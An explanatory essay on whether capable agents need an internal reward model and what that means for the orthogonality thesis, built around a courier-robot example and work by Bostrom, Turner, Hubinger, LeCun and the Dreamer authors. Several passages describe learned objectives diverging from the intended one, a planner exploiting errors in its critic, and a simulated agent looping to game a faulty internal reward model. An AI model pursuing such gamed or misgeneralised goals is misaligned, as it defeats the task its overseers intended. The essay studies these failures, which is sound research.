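# Whether capable agents need an internal reward model, and what that means for the orthogonality thesis

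## What is an internal reward model, and what does the orthogonality thesis claim?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently, so an extremely capable machine could pursue almost any goal, even one people would find pointless, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach. The philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated it in 2012, and it has since become a common premise in arguments about the risks of advanced AI.

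People often explain the orthogonality thesis by describing a machine with three parts. One part predicts what will happen, another searches for plans, and the third, called an internal reward model, scores the outcomes. An engineer gives the machine a different goal by replacing the reward model. But many trained systems act competently without any obvious part of this kind, which raises the questions of whether a capable agent needs one and whether the orthogonality thesis depends on this three-part picture.

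Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives numerical scores for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to raise those scores.

### One courier robot, three designs

Imagine a robot that carries post along an office corridor. At each step it can try to move north, south, east or west. Its destination, room 12, is three squares to the east. Walls run along the north and south sides, so trying to move in either direction leaves the robot where it was. Its makers subtract one point for every step and add ten points when it arrives.

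On the shortest trip, the robot therefore receives −1, −1 and then 9. These numbers are the reward signal. The reward function is the rule that generates them. Textbooks write it as *r*(*s*, *a*), the reward to expect after action *a* in state *s*. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The return is the sum of the rewards from now until the end of the trip, which is 7 at the start of this trip.

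The reward signal comes from outside the agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a robot similar to the courier. It earns one point for each empty can it collects and loses three whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. Sutton and Barto count the computation of reward as external even when the circuitry is inside the robot's body, because that computation defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. The agent may still know exactly how its rewards are computed. A robot that carries an accurate copy of the reward function and consults it when choosing has an internal reward model, even though the reward signal is external.

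In the first design, the courier robot plans its moves. Its world model is a floor plan from which it can work out where each move leads. Its reward model is a written score that gives ten points for reaching room 12 and subtracts one point per move. Its planner is a search procedure that uses the other two. Looking three moves ahead, the planner runs each of the 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible sequences through the floor plan and adds up the points. East, east, east scores 7 and every other sequence scores −3, so the robot goes east. If an engineer moves the ten points to room 3, at the western end of the corridor, the next search that looks far enough ahead sends the robot west, with the floor plan and search procedure unchanged. An agent whose world model, planner and reward model can each be replaced without changing the other two is called a factored agent.

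The second design has no floor plan. Over thousands of trips it has learned a value function, here a table that estimates the return for every move from every square, assuming the robot acts sensibly afterwards. For the current square, the table lists 7 for east, 6 for north and south (one wasted step) and 5 for west. The robot picks the move with the highest number. Each number combines the effects of room 12's position, the walls, the penalty for each move and the robot's own later behaviour. When the engineer moves the ten points to room 3, the robot keeps going to room 12 until new trips correct the table.

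The third design has only a learned policy. A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does; here it is a neural network that takes in a camera image and puts out a probability for each move, say 97 percent for east and 1 percent for each of the others. Training raised the probability of moves that led to high returns. The designers gave this robot no number for how good room 12 is and no separate prediction of where a move leads. (In the broad sense the other two robots have policies as well, since they too turn observations into moves. They compute each move from scores, which the third robot does not do in any obvious way.)

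In this corridor all three robots go east. Somebody watching from a doorway could not tell them apart.

### What "has a reward model" can mean

Someone who says the policy-only robot has a reward model may mean only that a reward signal shaped it during training. That is true, but it leaves open how the robot works now. This usage is common and can be a little misleading, because engineers often train a separate network to supply the signal and call that network "the reward model". That network is part of the training process and can be absent from the finished agent.

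A stronger claim is that the agent contains an explicit internal reward model, a distinct part that one can locate and replace. The planning courier's written score is such a part. The value table is harder to classify. It fits the general definition of an internal reward model, a part that scores outcomes or states and that the agent uses when it chooses or learns, because the robot consults the table's scores when it chooses, and anyone can locate them. But nobody can redirect the robot by changing one entry, because the scores can't be separated from the facts about the building. A table for room 3 needs a new number for nearly every square and move, and working those numbers out means solving the task again.

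An agent may also have an implicit reward model, a scoring that researchers can infer only from its behaviour or its weights. Suppose they put the policy-only robot in fifty unfamiliar buildings, and each time it takes the shortest route to room 12, around obstacles that never occurred in training. A short scoring rule, ten points for room 12 and minus one per move, would then be a good guide to its behaviour in another building. The researchers would have reason to search the weights for something that functions like that rule, even if no single part of the network corresponds to it.

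The weakest claim is that an observer can describe the behaviour as though the agent were maximising some score. This is nearly always possible. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without running any procedure to do so. They use the term "behavioral objective" for the objective that would be recovered by a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Arguably bricks and bottle caps have such an objective too, because a reward function that gives 1 if the object does what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise, fits the behaviour perfectly, though it is useless for prediction.

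In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong draws a related distinction between two kinds of utility function, a function that assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. Programmers write a prescriptive utility function into an agent, which then maximises it. A descriptive utility function formalises preferences that the agent has in some other form. Armstrong also offers an informal test for whether an agent has a goal, which is whether it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. The policy-only courier passes if it finds room 12 from anywhere in the building. It fails if it goes east whatever its surroundings, even though it performs perfectly in the corridor where it learned. There is probably no sharp boundary between an implicit reward model and a mere description. The more situations a short scoring rule predicts correctly, the stronger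 the case that the rule reflects something about the agent.

### From a training signal to an internal goal

It is tempting to suppose that a system trained on a reward signal will end up with that reward as its goal. The mechanics of training do not support this as a general rule. REINFORCE, a basic method for training a policy, changes the network's parameters after each trip by an amount of the form

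step size × return × gradient of log π(*a* | *s*),

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy gave to the move it made, and the gradient is the direction of change in the parameters that most increases the logarithm of that probability. The return sets how strongly the update pushes. It is not among the network's inputs, and the formula does not require the network to predict it or to represent it anywhere. After a trip that earned 7, the robot becomes more likely to go east when it sees a similar corridor.

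In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests something desirable. His example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a trainer presses a button to reward it. Each press strengthens whatever computation was active at the time, perhaps one that recognises rubbish in the middle of the camera image and triggers a grab. The robot may later learn what the button does and how a press would change the robot itself, but by then its dispositions concern rubbish. Pressing the button would turn it into a machine that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish on the floor, so when it plans from its existing dispositions, it has no reason to press.

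Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward with the task undone to completing the task for no reward. The courier would qualify if it sat still while somebody fed points into its meter, and refused to deliver once the meter was off. The definition concerns behavior and does not require the agent to represent reward explicitly, so any of the three designs could in principle meet it.

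An obvious objection is that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward, so agents that aim at reward should win. Turner replies that selecting for reward selects equally for everything that always accompanies it. In the courier's training, reaching room 12, reaching the eastern end of the corridor and collecting ten points happen together on every trip, so we have no reason from the training record to pick one of them as the learned goal. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things. His reply removes the presumption that reward becomes the goal, but it does not rule out that possibility, and Turner grants that some people do seem to value reward for its own sake.

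Turner added a note in 2023 that limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which train a policy directly and without a world model. The courier with the value table falls outside that scope. It is a harder case because the entries in its table predict the reward signal, and the robot uses them to choose actions. A planner whose written score copies the training reward is a clear exception, since it was built to search for reward. Turner had also not analysed language models that developers first train on text and then train with reinforcement learning. The text includes descriptions of rewards and of machines that seek them, so computations concerning reward may exist before the first reinforcement learning update, and later updates may strengthen them.

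Once training stops, the makers can unplug the meter and the robot still goes east. The essay *Two notions of a goal* makes the general point that an agent with a training cut-off keeps choosing actions after feedback has stopped shaping it, while in continual learners such as humans both processes happen at once. That may be part of why people so easily confuse the two.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the base objective from the mesa-objective. The base objective, which programmers specify, is the criterion by which the training process selects among possible systems. In reinforcement learning, this is generally the expected return. The mesa-objective is the criterion that the trained system itself uses to select among its possible outputs ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). Nobody specifies the mesa-objective, so it is whatever objective the training process happened to find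 that led to good performance in training.

Their example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. On the training mazes, an objective that gives a reward of 1 for reaching something red produces exactly the same results. The two objectives diverge only in a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. There, an agent that had learned the second objective would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

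A trained model need not have a mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The planning courier fits this definition, but a policy that only stores good responses does not, however well it performs, because the definition concerns internal structure rather than input-output behaviour. The maze agent's walk towards a red object would therefore not by itself reveal a mesa-objective, since an agent with only a learned habit of approaching red would make the same walk. Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is no general and precise definition of an optimizer, and that this, together with how little anyone can learn from inspecting the inside of a neural network, would make it hard to establish whether a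 given model is one.

### The wording of the orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states the orthogonality thesis: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can ..." This means that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal serves some further end. "Intelligence" here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. An agent that reasons very well in pursuit of a worthless goal therefore counts as intelligent, though Bostrom leaves open whether it is also rational.

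He attaches some caveats. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complex motivations. An agent may only count as having a set of motivations if they are functionally integrated with its decision processes, which takes processing power. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote, he adds that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal. This wording does not mention a separate reward model, and the remark about integration is compatible with goals spread through the whole decision process.

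Armstrong considers the thesis false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, and an agent that wanted to become much less efficient, for example, would be unlikely to have reached high intelligence. An agent also cannot function if its goal is so complex that describing it takes five planets' worth of material. His restricted version is that highly intelligent agents can, in theory, exist with more or less any final goal of feasible complexity that does not refer to the agent's intelligence. For agents that people could build, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence places extremely little constraint on their final goals.

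Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for any computationally tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal itself. In the entry's thought experiment, aliens offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip, and people have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. Under the strong form, an agent that pursues paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as those well-paid people. The strong form would be false if, for example, such an agent could keep its goal only by remaining unable to notice something true about itself.

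Both forms of the thesis, as Arbital states them, concern the whole space of possible designs, so they do not require every architecture to accept every goal. The entry gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent with bounded computing time, whose formulation only allows it to care about functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily adapt it to care about the number of diamonds in the world, but this does not refute the thesis, because another architecture might be able to have that goal.

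It is less clear how much inefficiency the thesis allows. In the discussion under the entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that the thesis is true if a paperclip maximiser could have, say, 95 percent of the cognitive efficiency of any other agent with equal resources, and about the same technology. Paul Christiano had understood the thesis to require that the gap shrink to nothing as systems become more sophisticated. If a separate goal component made an agent three percent less efficient, the thesis could still be true on Yudkowsky's reading. On Christiano's, it would be false if the loss persisted at every level of sophistication and no other design avoided it.

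Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* makes a different distinction. Design orthogonality is the claim that, for any goal, one could build an agent that pursues it. Runtime orthogonality is the ability of a single agent to switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. A workshop that can train a policy-only courier for whichever room the customer names has design orthogonality over rooms, even though no courier can change its destination once it leaves the workshop. The planning courier has runtime orthogonality over the same rooms. Millidge argues that runtime orthogonality requires substantial resources. One reader objected that design orthogonality is the core of the thesis. Millidge accepted the point and wondered whether "well factoredness" would be a better name for his subject.

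### Three senses of "need"

The claim that a capable agent needs an internal reward model is also ambiguous. It may mean that such a model is logically necessary, so that no possible agent could perform at that level without one. A single counterexample would refute this claim, however much memory or computation it required. In the courier's case, one counterexample is a machine that looks up its moves in a printed list with the right move for every square. The list contains no scores, but the machine delivers the post as well as the planner does.

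Or it may mean that the part is necessary in practice, because no agent could reach that performance without it given the memory, computing time and training data available to its builders. The printed list is not a counterexample here once the robot has to deal with a whole city, with its traffic, weather and locked doors, because nobody could compile or store an entry for every situation. Whether a part is necessary in this sense depends on the available resources and the range of tasks.

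A third possibility is that people who say "need" are predicting that the usual training methods are likely to produce agents with an internal reward model. Training might produce one that the agent could do without. It might also miss a more efficient and better design, because methods such as gradient descent improve a network in small steps, and, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, such a search can miss a good algorithm if all the algorithms close to it perform badly. Finding reward models in many trained networks would therefore not establish that those networks need them in either of the other senses. An engineer with a proof that agents can manage without a reward model still wouldn't know whether the next training run will produce one.

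## Why might a capable agent need one?

People who think a capable agent needs an internal reward model usually mean that it needs one in practice, not that every possible agent must have one. One of their arguments is based on planning in situations the agent never met in training, and the other on learning that continues after the reward signal has stopped.

### Planning in an unfamiliar place

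Suppose the courier enters a building for the first time, with a floor plan but no stored moves. It can predict that the left corridor leads to a stairwell and the right one to a lift. These predictions don't determine which way it should go, because a robot delivering to the basement and one looking for a power socket could use the same floor plan. To choose, the robot needs something that ranks the predicted outcomes.

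The argument has three premises: the agent has no reliable stored response, it chooses by predicting where several possible actions lead, and those predictions are neutral between goals. If all three are true, something in the agent must rank outcomes.

Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, write this kind of choice as a formula. The agent simulates many sequences of actions from the present time *t* up to a horizon *T*, and takes the sequence with the highest expected value of

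γ*ₜ* *r*(*g*, *sₜ*) + … + γ*_T−1_* *r*(*g*, *s_T−1_*) + γ*_T_* *V*(*s_T_*).

Here *r*(*g*, *s*) is the reward for state *s* given goal *g*, *V* is a value function that covers everything after the horizon, and the weights γ shrink with time. The world model gives the probability of each state but not its score. Xing and colleagues leave the scoring to an outside function, such as a critic that compares the simulated outcome with the goal.

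The formula has a separate term for reward, but an agent can follow it without a separate reward model. With a horizon of one step, the only reward term is for the present state, which is the same whatever the agent does next, so the agent's choice depends only on *V*. Like the courier's value table, *V* mixes the goal with facts about the building. At the other extreme, an agent that simulates to the end of its task can add up the rewards and drop *V*. The argument therefore shows that a planner needs some evaluation of outcomes, but not that the evaluation is a distinct part that an engineer could replace.

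Before each move, MuZero, a game-playing system that DeepMind published in 2020, searches a tree of imagined moves, using a learned model that predicts the reward, the value and the likely next move at every branch. In Atari games, where points arrive throughout play, the search uses the predicted rewards. In chess and Go, the only reward comes at the end, so DeepMind did not train the reward predictor and relied on the predicted value, an estimate of who will win.

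The second premise is easier to deny. An agent in a new situation does not need to predict and compare anything if its policy generalises well enough, as the policy-only courier's did when it found room 12 in fifty unfamiliar buildings. The case for planning therefore depends on how far such generalisation goes. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2022) argues for planning. A designer can program or train specific behaviour, or can define an objective and let the agent search for actions that satisfy it. He considers the second approach simpler to engineer and more robust, because the agent can look for another way to reach its objective when unexpected conditions would invalidate a behaviour fixed in advance.

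### Rats and a spoiled food

Psychologists have a standard test for whether an animal consults the value of an outcome when it acts. In the version that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981, hungry rats first learned to press a lever for food pellets. Then, with no lever present, the experimenters repeatedly let some of the rats eat the pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, until they refused the pellets. Other rats also became ill, but not after eating the pellets. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever and counted presses without delivering any food.

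The food tray had to be empty during the test, because a rat that pressed the lever and received a disgusting pellet could learn from that experience that pressing is bad. Without pellets, the rat could use only its earlier knowledge that the lever produced them and its new dislike of them. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others. They had never experienced the lever and the nasty food together, so they must have combined the two pieces of information.

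Adams reported in 1982 that spoiling the food reduced pressing after 100 rewarded presses but made no reliable difference after 500. The rats with more practice kept pressing for food they would not eat. Psychologists call the first pattern goal-directed and the second habitual. The well-practised rat is like the courier with the value table, which keeps going to room 12 after the reward has moved.

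The early result is good evidence for a separable evaluation, at least in rats, because the experimenters changed the value of the pellets without changing what the rats knew about the lever. It doesn't show that a rat simulates the outcome when it presses. Between the illness and the test, its brain might have replayed old presses and corrected a stored value for pressing. The brain would still have to predict what the lever produces and evaluate it, but it would do so before the test.

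Practice also produces habits less reliably than textbook accounts tend to suggest. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods can still adjust their behavior when one food is spoiled, even after long training. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to create habits in people by extended training had failed. Practice can remove the evaluation from an action, but only under some conditions. And because these animals have both systems, we can infer little from them about whether an agent could manage with habits alone.

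### LeCun's cost module

LeCun's proposed architecture has both ways of acting. In Mode-1, a policy turns the perceived state directly into an action, without using the world model or any score. In Mode-2, an actor module proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and a cost module gives each state a number called its energy, where lower is better. The actor revises the sequence until the total energy is low, carries out the first action or first few, and then plans again from the newly perceived state.

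The cost module is about as explicit as an internal reward model can be. It has two halves. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and computes how bad a state is right now, with terms for things like physical damage, low battery charge or lack of human company. The critic is a trainable network that estimates what the intrinsic cost will be later on. To train it, the agent stores each state together with the time and its intrinsic cost. It then retrieves an old state and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between the critic's estimate for that state and the intrinsic cost that came later. The total is a weighted sum,

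*C*(*s*) = Σ *uᵢ* ICᵢ(*s*) + Σ *vⱼ* TCⱼ(*s*),

where the ICs are the fixed terms and the TCs the trained ones. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights *u* and *v*, so the same agent can pursue different subgoals at different times.

LeCun insists that neither learning nor anyone outside the agent should be able to alter the intrinsic cost, because otherwise behaviour could collapse or drift. Dawid and LeCun (2023) point out in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that this design also differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, because the agent knows its cost function and can work out the cost of an imagined action without taking it. A reinforcement learner without a model of its reward has to act to find out what the reward is.

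This is a proposal for a machine, so it is evidence of what one researcher thinks would work. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) listed exactly how to train the critic and how to build the configurator among the details still to be defined. Parts of the scheme have since appeared in working systems. In *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025), an actor proposes plans, a world model simulates their effects, a critic scores them, and the system picks the plan with the best score.

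A planner can also exploit errors in a separate scorer. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the researcher Steve Byrnes notes that the critic learns from past states but has to judge plans unlike anything in the agent's past. If it mistakenly gives a strange plan a very low cost, a search for low-cost plans will tend to find that plan. A wider search therefore needs a more accurate scorer. A planner needs a way to evaluate plans, but having one doesn't guarantee competent behaviour.

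### One cycle of imagination in Dreamer

Dreamer is a series of agents that learn by practising inside their own world model. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe the fourth version in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recorded play alone, without interacting with the game during training. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

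First the world model learns from video to predict what the screen will show after each action. The developers then add two small output networks, or heads. The policy head learns to predict what the recorded player does next, and the reward head learns to predict the rewards in the recordings. Both receive a description of the current task. After that, Dreamer 4 improves on the recorded players by repeating this cycle:

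1. It takes a moment from a recording as its starting point.
2. The policy head picks an action, the world model generates the next situation, and the two alternate until there is an imagined sequence.
3. The reward head predicts a reward for each situation in the sequence, and a value head estimates how much reward is still to come.
4. Working backwards from the end, the algorithm combines these numbers into a return for every step.
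5. Training makes an action more probable if the return was at least as high as the value head's estimate, and less probable if it was lower.

Predicted reward enters at step 3, and what the agent learns depends on it. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the calculation in step 4 as

*Rₜ* = *rₜ* + γ[(1 − λ)*V*(*sₜ₊₁*) + λ*Rₜ₊₁*],

where *rₜ* is the predicted reward, γ discounts the future, and λ sets how far to rely on the rest of the imagined sequence instead of the value head's estimate.

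Suppose an agent imagines a sequence of two steps, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.5. The reward head predicts 0 for the first step and 1 for the second. The value head gives 0.5 for the starting situation, 0.4 for the next and 0.2 for the last. The return at the second step is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. The return at the first step is 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8, which is above the value head's estimate of 0.5, so the first action becomes more probable. If the reward head had predicted 0 for the second step, the returns would have been 0.2 at the second step and 0.3 at the first. Because 0.3 is below 0.5, the same action in the same imagined world would have become less probable.

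When the trained agent plays, the policy head chooses actions without needing the reward head. Dreamer 4 therefore uses its explicit internal reward model for learning, whereas MuZero uses its predictions while choosing a move. Dreamer 4's design also keeps the task out of the world model. The part of the network that handles the task has access to the world model's representations, but no task information flows back into them, so the predicted future depends on the agent's actions and not on its goal. In principle, an engineer could attach a reward head for a new goal without changing the world model, but the policy would still need another round of imagination training.

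The boundary is less clear in the previous version, DreamerV3. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) lists DreamerV3's reward predictor as part of the world model, along with the component that predicts the next state. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests designs that use three different kinds of network to carry information forward in time, and every design includes a head that predicts reward.

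Whether an agent needs an internal reward model depends on how it learns. *Dream to Remember* (2026), which applies imagination training to robots, states that training inside a world model needs a reward that can be computed on imagined states without using the real environment. It uses a small classifier that predicts whether an imagined state completes the task. The researchers trained no such classifier for a second world model because that model was not accurate enough to improve a policy inside it. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) also treats accurate rewards as necessary for using a video model as a training ground. Both papers support the claim that an agent that improves through imagined experience needs a way to score what it imagines. An agent that learns from real trials can take its reward from outside.

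### Learning when nobody keeps score

An agent may eventually stop receiving reward from outside. A child's parents aren't always there to praise it, and a robot's makers may not be present everywhere it works. If the agent keeps learning by reinforcement, each update needs a reward value, and the agent has to produce that value itself when nobody supplies it.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) tested this in *Value Internalization* with a simple simulation. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square. It loses 0.045 points for each step forward. A simulated caregiver gives it 0.4 points whenever it reaches the green square, and it learns to go there efficiently. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver leaves. The agent still loses points for moving but no longer gains any for reaching the square, and its performance soon drops to zero.

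A second agent also has a network called an internal social reward model. While the caregiver is present, this network learns to predict the caregiver's reward for each state and action. After the caregiver leaves, the agent keeps learning from the network's predictions instead. This agent continued to reach the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

The agent with the internal reward model also did better on harder grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents with one obstacle and tested them with five. An agent that had stopped learning when the caregiver left solved some of the new grids. The agent with the reward model kept practising on them and scored significantly higher, and its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of an agent that still received the caregiver's real rewards. They attribute this to the reward model having an easier task than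 the policy, since it only has to recognise that a particular move deserves praise, while the policy has to produce the whole route. The reward model may therefore still work when the obstacles change and the learned route fails.

The same mechanism preserved helpful behaviour. In another set of grids, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a different character reached the green square, which the character could only do if the agent moved a boulder out of the way. The agent kept moving boulders after the caregiver left if it had an internal reward model, but stopped if it didn't.

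All this depends on the quality of the internal model. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the model on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward kept rising after the caregiver left, but it reached the green square less and less often. It had learned to move in loops that the faulty model scored highly. Small overestimates in the model's scores would hardly matter to an agent that had stopped learning, but this agent was still learning and came to pursue them.

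The experiment supports the argument for agents of this kind, but it doesn't show that capable agents in general need an internal reward model. The first agent forgot its task because it was still learning from a signal that now contained only penalties. If the researchers had frozen its weights, it would have kept walking to the green square, much as the courier does after its makers unplug the meter. The frozen agent in the harder test kept some of its skill. The researchers also built the internal reward model as a separate network, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce one.

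Some continued learning doesn't require evaluating outcomes. An agent can improve its world model by comparing its predictions with what happens next. The robots in *Dream to Remember* rehearse their old skills in imagination without any reward, and need a reward only to get better at a task. An agent can also reward itself for something other than its original goal. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) describes systems that seek out novelty or situations they predict badly. Such rewards keep an agent exploring, but they wouldn't keep a courier delivering post. The argument supports only the claim that an agent needs some internal evaluation to improve at a goal by trial and error when it has no outside reward and no examples to copy.

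### The brain as a system with innate rewards

Humans and other animals keep learning all their lives, mostly without a trainer. Byrnes has an account of how the brain does this, which he considers close to LeCun's architecture in many of its assumptions. One part of the brain learns a world model and generates thoughts, including plans. A learned value function estimates how good or bad each thought is. Older, largely innate circuits either use that estimate or override it when they have better information, such as pain from a stubbed toe. Each correction changes the value function, so similar thoughts feel better or worse next time.

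On this account, when a tired person thinks of fetching a sweet from the kitchen, eating the sweet adds to the thought's value and having to stand up subtracts from it. The sum determines whether the person goes. The innate circuits respond to sugar and fatigue, not to kitchens, but the value function has learned over the years which thoughts tend to lead to sugar or fatigue.

Whether this amounts to an internal reward model depends partly on where one draws the agent's boundary. By Sutton and Barto's rule, the innate circuits are outside the agent even though they are inside the skull. The learned value function is inside the agent by any definition, and the person uses it to score plans and choose among them. But it is a product of that person's whole history, so replacing it would be very different from editing a line in a planner's scoring function.

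One objection is that clever, reflective people do much of their evaluating in the world model. Someone who asks "what am I actually trying to achieve here?" forms a belief about their goals and may then plan from it. If the value function learns to rely on such beliefs, it may end up only passing on judgements made elsewhere. The reply is that a belief about one's goals is still a thought, and doesn't motivate action unless the value function scores it as worth acting on. Both sides can accept that the brain evaluates, but they disagree about whether the value function still holds the important information in a very capable mind. The answer affects how much one could change by replacing it.

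### Goals as predictions and goals as limits

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed active inference, a theory that describes behaviour without a reward function. An agent has a model of what it expects to observe, and some of those expectations come from the kind of thing it is. A healthy person, for example, expects a body temperature of about 37 °C and acts to keep it there. In this theory, wanting something means predicting it and acting to make the prediction come true.

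In the usual mathematical version, the agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy. One term of this quantity measures how far the observations predicted under a plan differ from the preferred ones, and another measures how ambiguous those observations would be. We can ignore the second term here and suppose that the courier robot's preferences give probability 0.9 to observing room 12 and 0.1 to observing anywhere else. Going east leads to exactly those probabilities, so the difference is 0. Going west never leads to room 12, so the difference is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3, and the robot goes east.

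The preferred probabilities serve as a reward function. If room 3 had the 0.9 instead, the robot would go west, with its knowledge of the building unchanged. Programmers who implement the theory commonly store the preferences in a separate array, which makes them at least as easy to replace as the planning courier's score. Unlike an agent that maximizes reward, this one tries to match a distribution rather than collect as much of something as it can. A plan certain to reach room 12 would therefore score about 0.1, slightly worse than one that gets there nine times out of ten. The agent still ranks what it predicts. The preferences would be hard to locate only if a single network learned them together with everything else it predicts, in which case the evaluation would be implicit.

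Another alternative is to give the agent limits instead of a quantity to maximise. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, criticises David Silver and colleagues' hypothesis that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligent behaviour. One of their examples is a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness and so has to learn about utensils, people and language. Glukhov answers that such a robot might clean the kitchen by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the family, so it needs to know beforehand what it must not do. He adds that people often cannot compute a reward function for their choices and rely instead on norms, customs and habits.

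He grants that designers can put the constraints into the reward, although somebody then has to revise them whenever a parakeet or a toddler joins the household. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* describes how designers can do this by adding safety rules to the planner's cost function as penalties. Even a rule that never becomes a penalty ranks predicted outcomes on two levels, acceptable and unacceptable. If several plans are acceptable, the agent can take the first one it finds, so it needs no finer scale.

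Acting from habit or custom doesn't require predicting and comparing outcomes each time. A cook can always turn the pan handle away from the edge of the stove without considering whether a child might get burned. The habit was presumably worth acquiring because it prevents such burns, but the cook may have compared the outcomes years ago, or someone else may have done so.

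## Can it be proved that capable behaviour requires one?

The argument from planning applies only to agents that plan. A general proof that capable agents need an internal reward model would have to start from what an agent achieves, whatever its design, and show that some part of the agent scores outcomes. A well-known theorem in economics can look like such a proof.

### Choices that fit a utility function

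John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent with consistent enough preferences behaves as though it maximised a utility function. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states the theorem in terms of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The agent's preferences have to meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
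- Transitivity: its preferences never run in a circle.
- Continuity: a small change in the probabilities never abruptly reverses a preference.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.

If all four hold, there is a function *u* that gives each outcome ω a number, such that the agent weakly prefers lottery *L* to lottery *M* exactly when

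Σ *L*(ω)*u*(ω) ≥ Σ *M*(ω)*u*(ω).

The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

An observer can work out an agent's utilities from its choices. Suppose a courier robot prefers room 12 to room 8, and room 8 to room 3. The observer assigns 1 to room 12 and 0 to room 3, then offers the robot a choice between going to room 8 for certain and a lottery that leads to room 12 with probability *p* and otherwise to room 3. If the robot is indifferent when *p* = 0.7, the utility of room 8 is 0.7. The robot may not store that number at all, and could be consulting a long printed list of answers to such offers.

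One reason to expect consistent preferences is that other agents can exploit inconsistent ones. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, with less money. Levine suggests that competition may therefore favour agents that are well modelled as maximising something, even if nobody designed them that way. But this competition acts on choices, so it doesn't favour one design over another that makes the same choices. Levine also notes that exact maximisation requires unlimited computation, because the agent must update its beliefs perfectly and compare an exponentially large number of possible futures. Real agents can at best approximate it.

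### Does agent-like behaviour require agent-like parts?

In 2019 the researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. The *Agent-Structure Problem* index page on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this work appears, lists posts on the question up to March 2026.

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) sketches what a mathematical answer might look like. His working hypothesis is that an agent has a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values, which it uses to choose the outcome it prefers. The planning courier has the same three parts, but Altair does not require that an engineer could replace each one independently. He uses "policy" in the broad sense that covers all three couriers.

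His procedure is to run every policy in every environment of a large class, score each one, and discard those that score too low. The question is whether the remaining policies have the three parts. The environments have to be varied, or a trivial rule can pass. For example, a policy that keeps to the left wall always gets out of a maze without loops, but nobody would want to call it an agent.

Even with varied environments, a policy can pass the test without any interesting structure, because any policy that performs well could be matched by a giant lookup table, like the courier's printed list but with a row for each sequence of observations. Altair proposes to rule out such tables by limiting the length of a policy's description. If the robot can receive 10 different observations and acts for 20 steps, the table needs 10 rows for the first step, 100 for the second, and so on up to 10²⁰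 for the last, or about 1.1 × 10²⁰ rows in total. At one byte per row, it would fill about 110 million one-terabyte disks. A program that computes the same actions might fit on a page if the actions follow some regularity.

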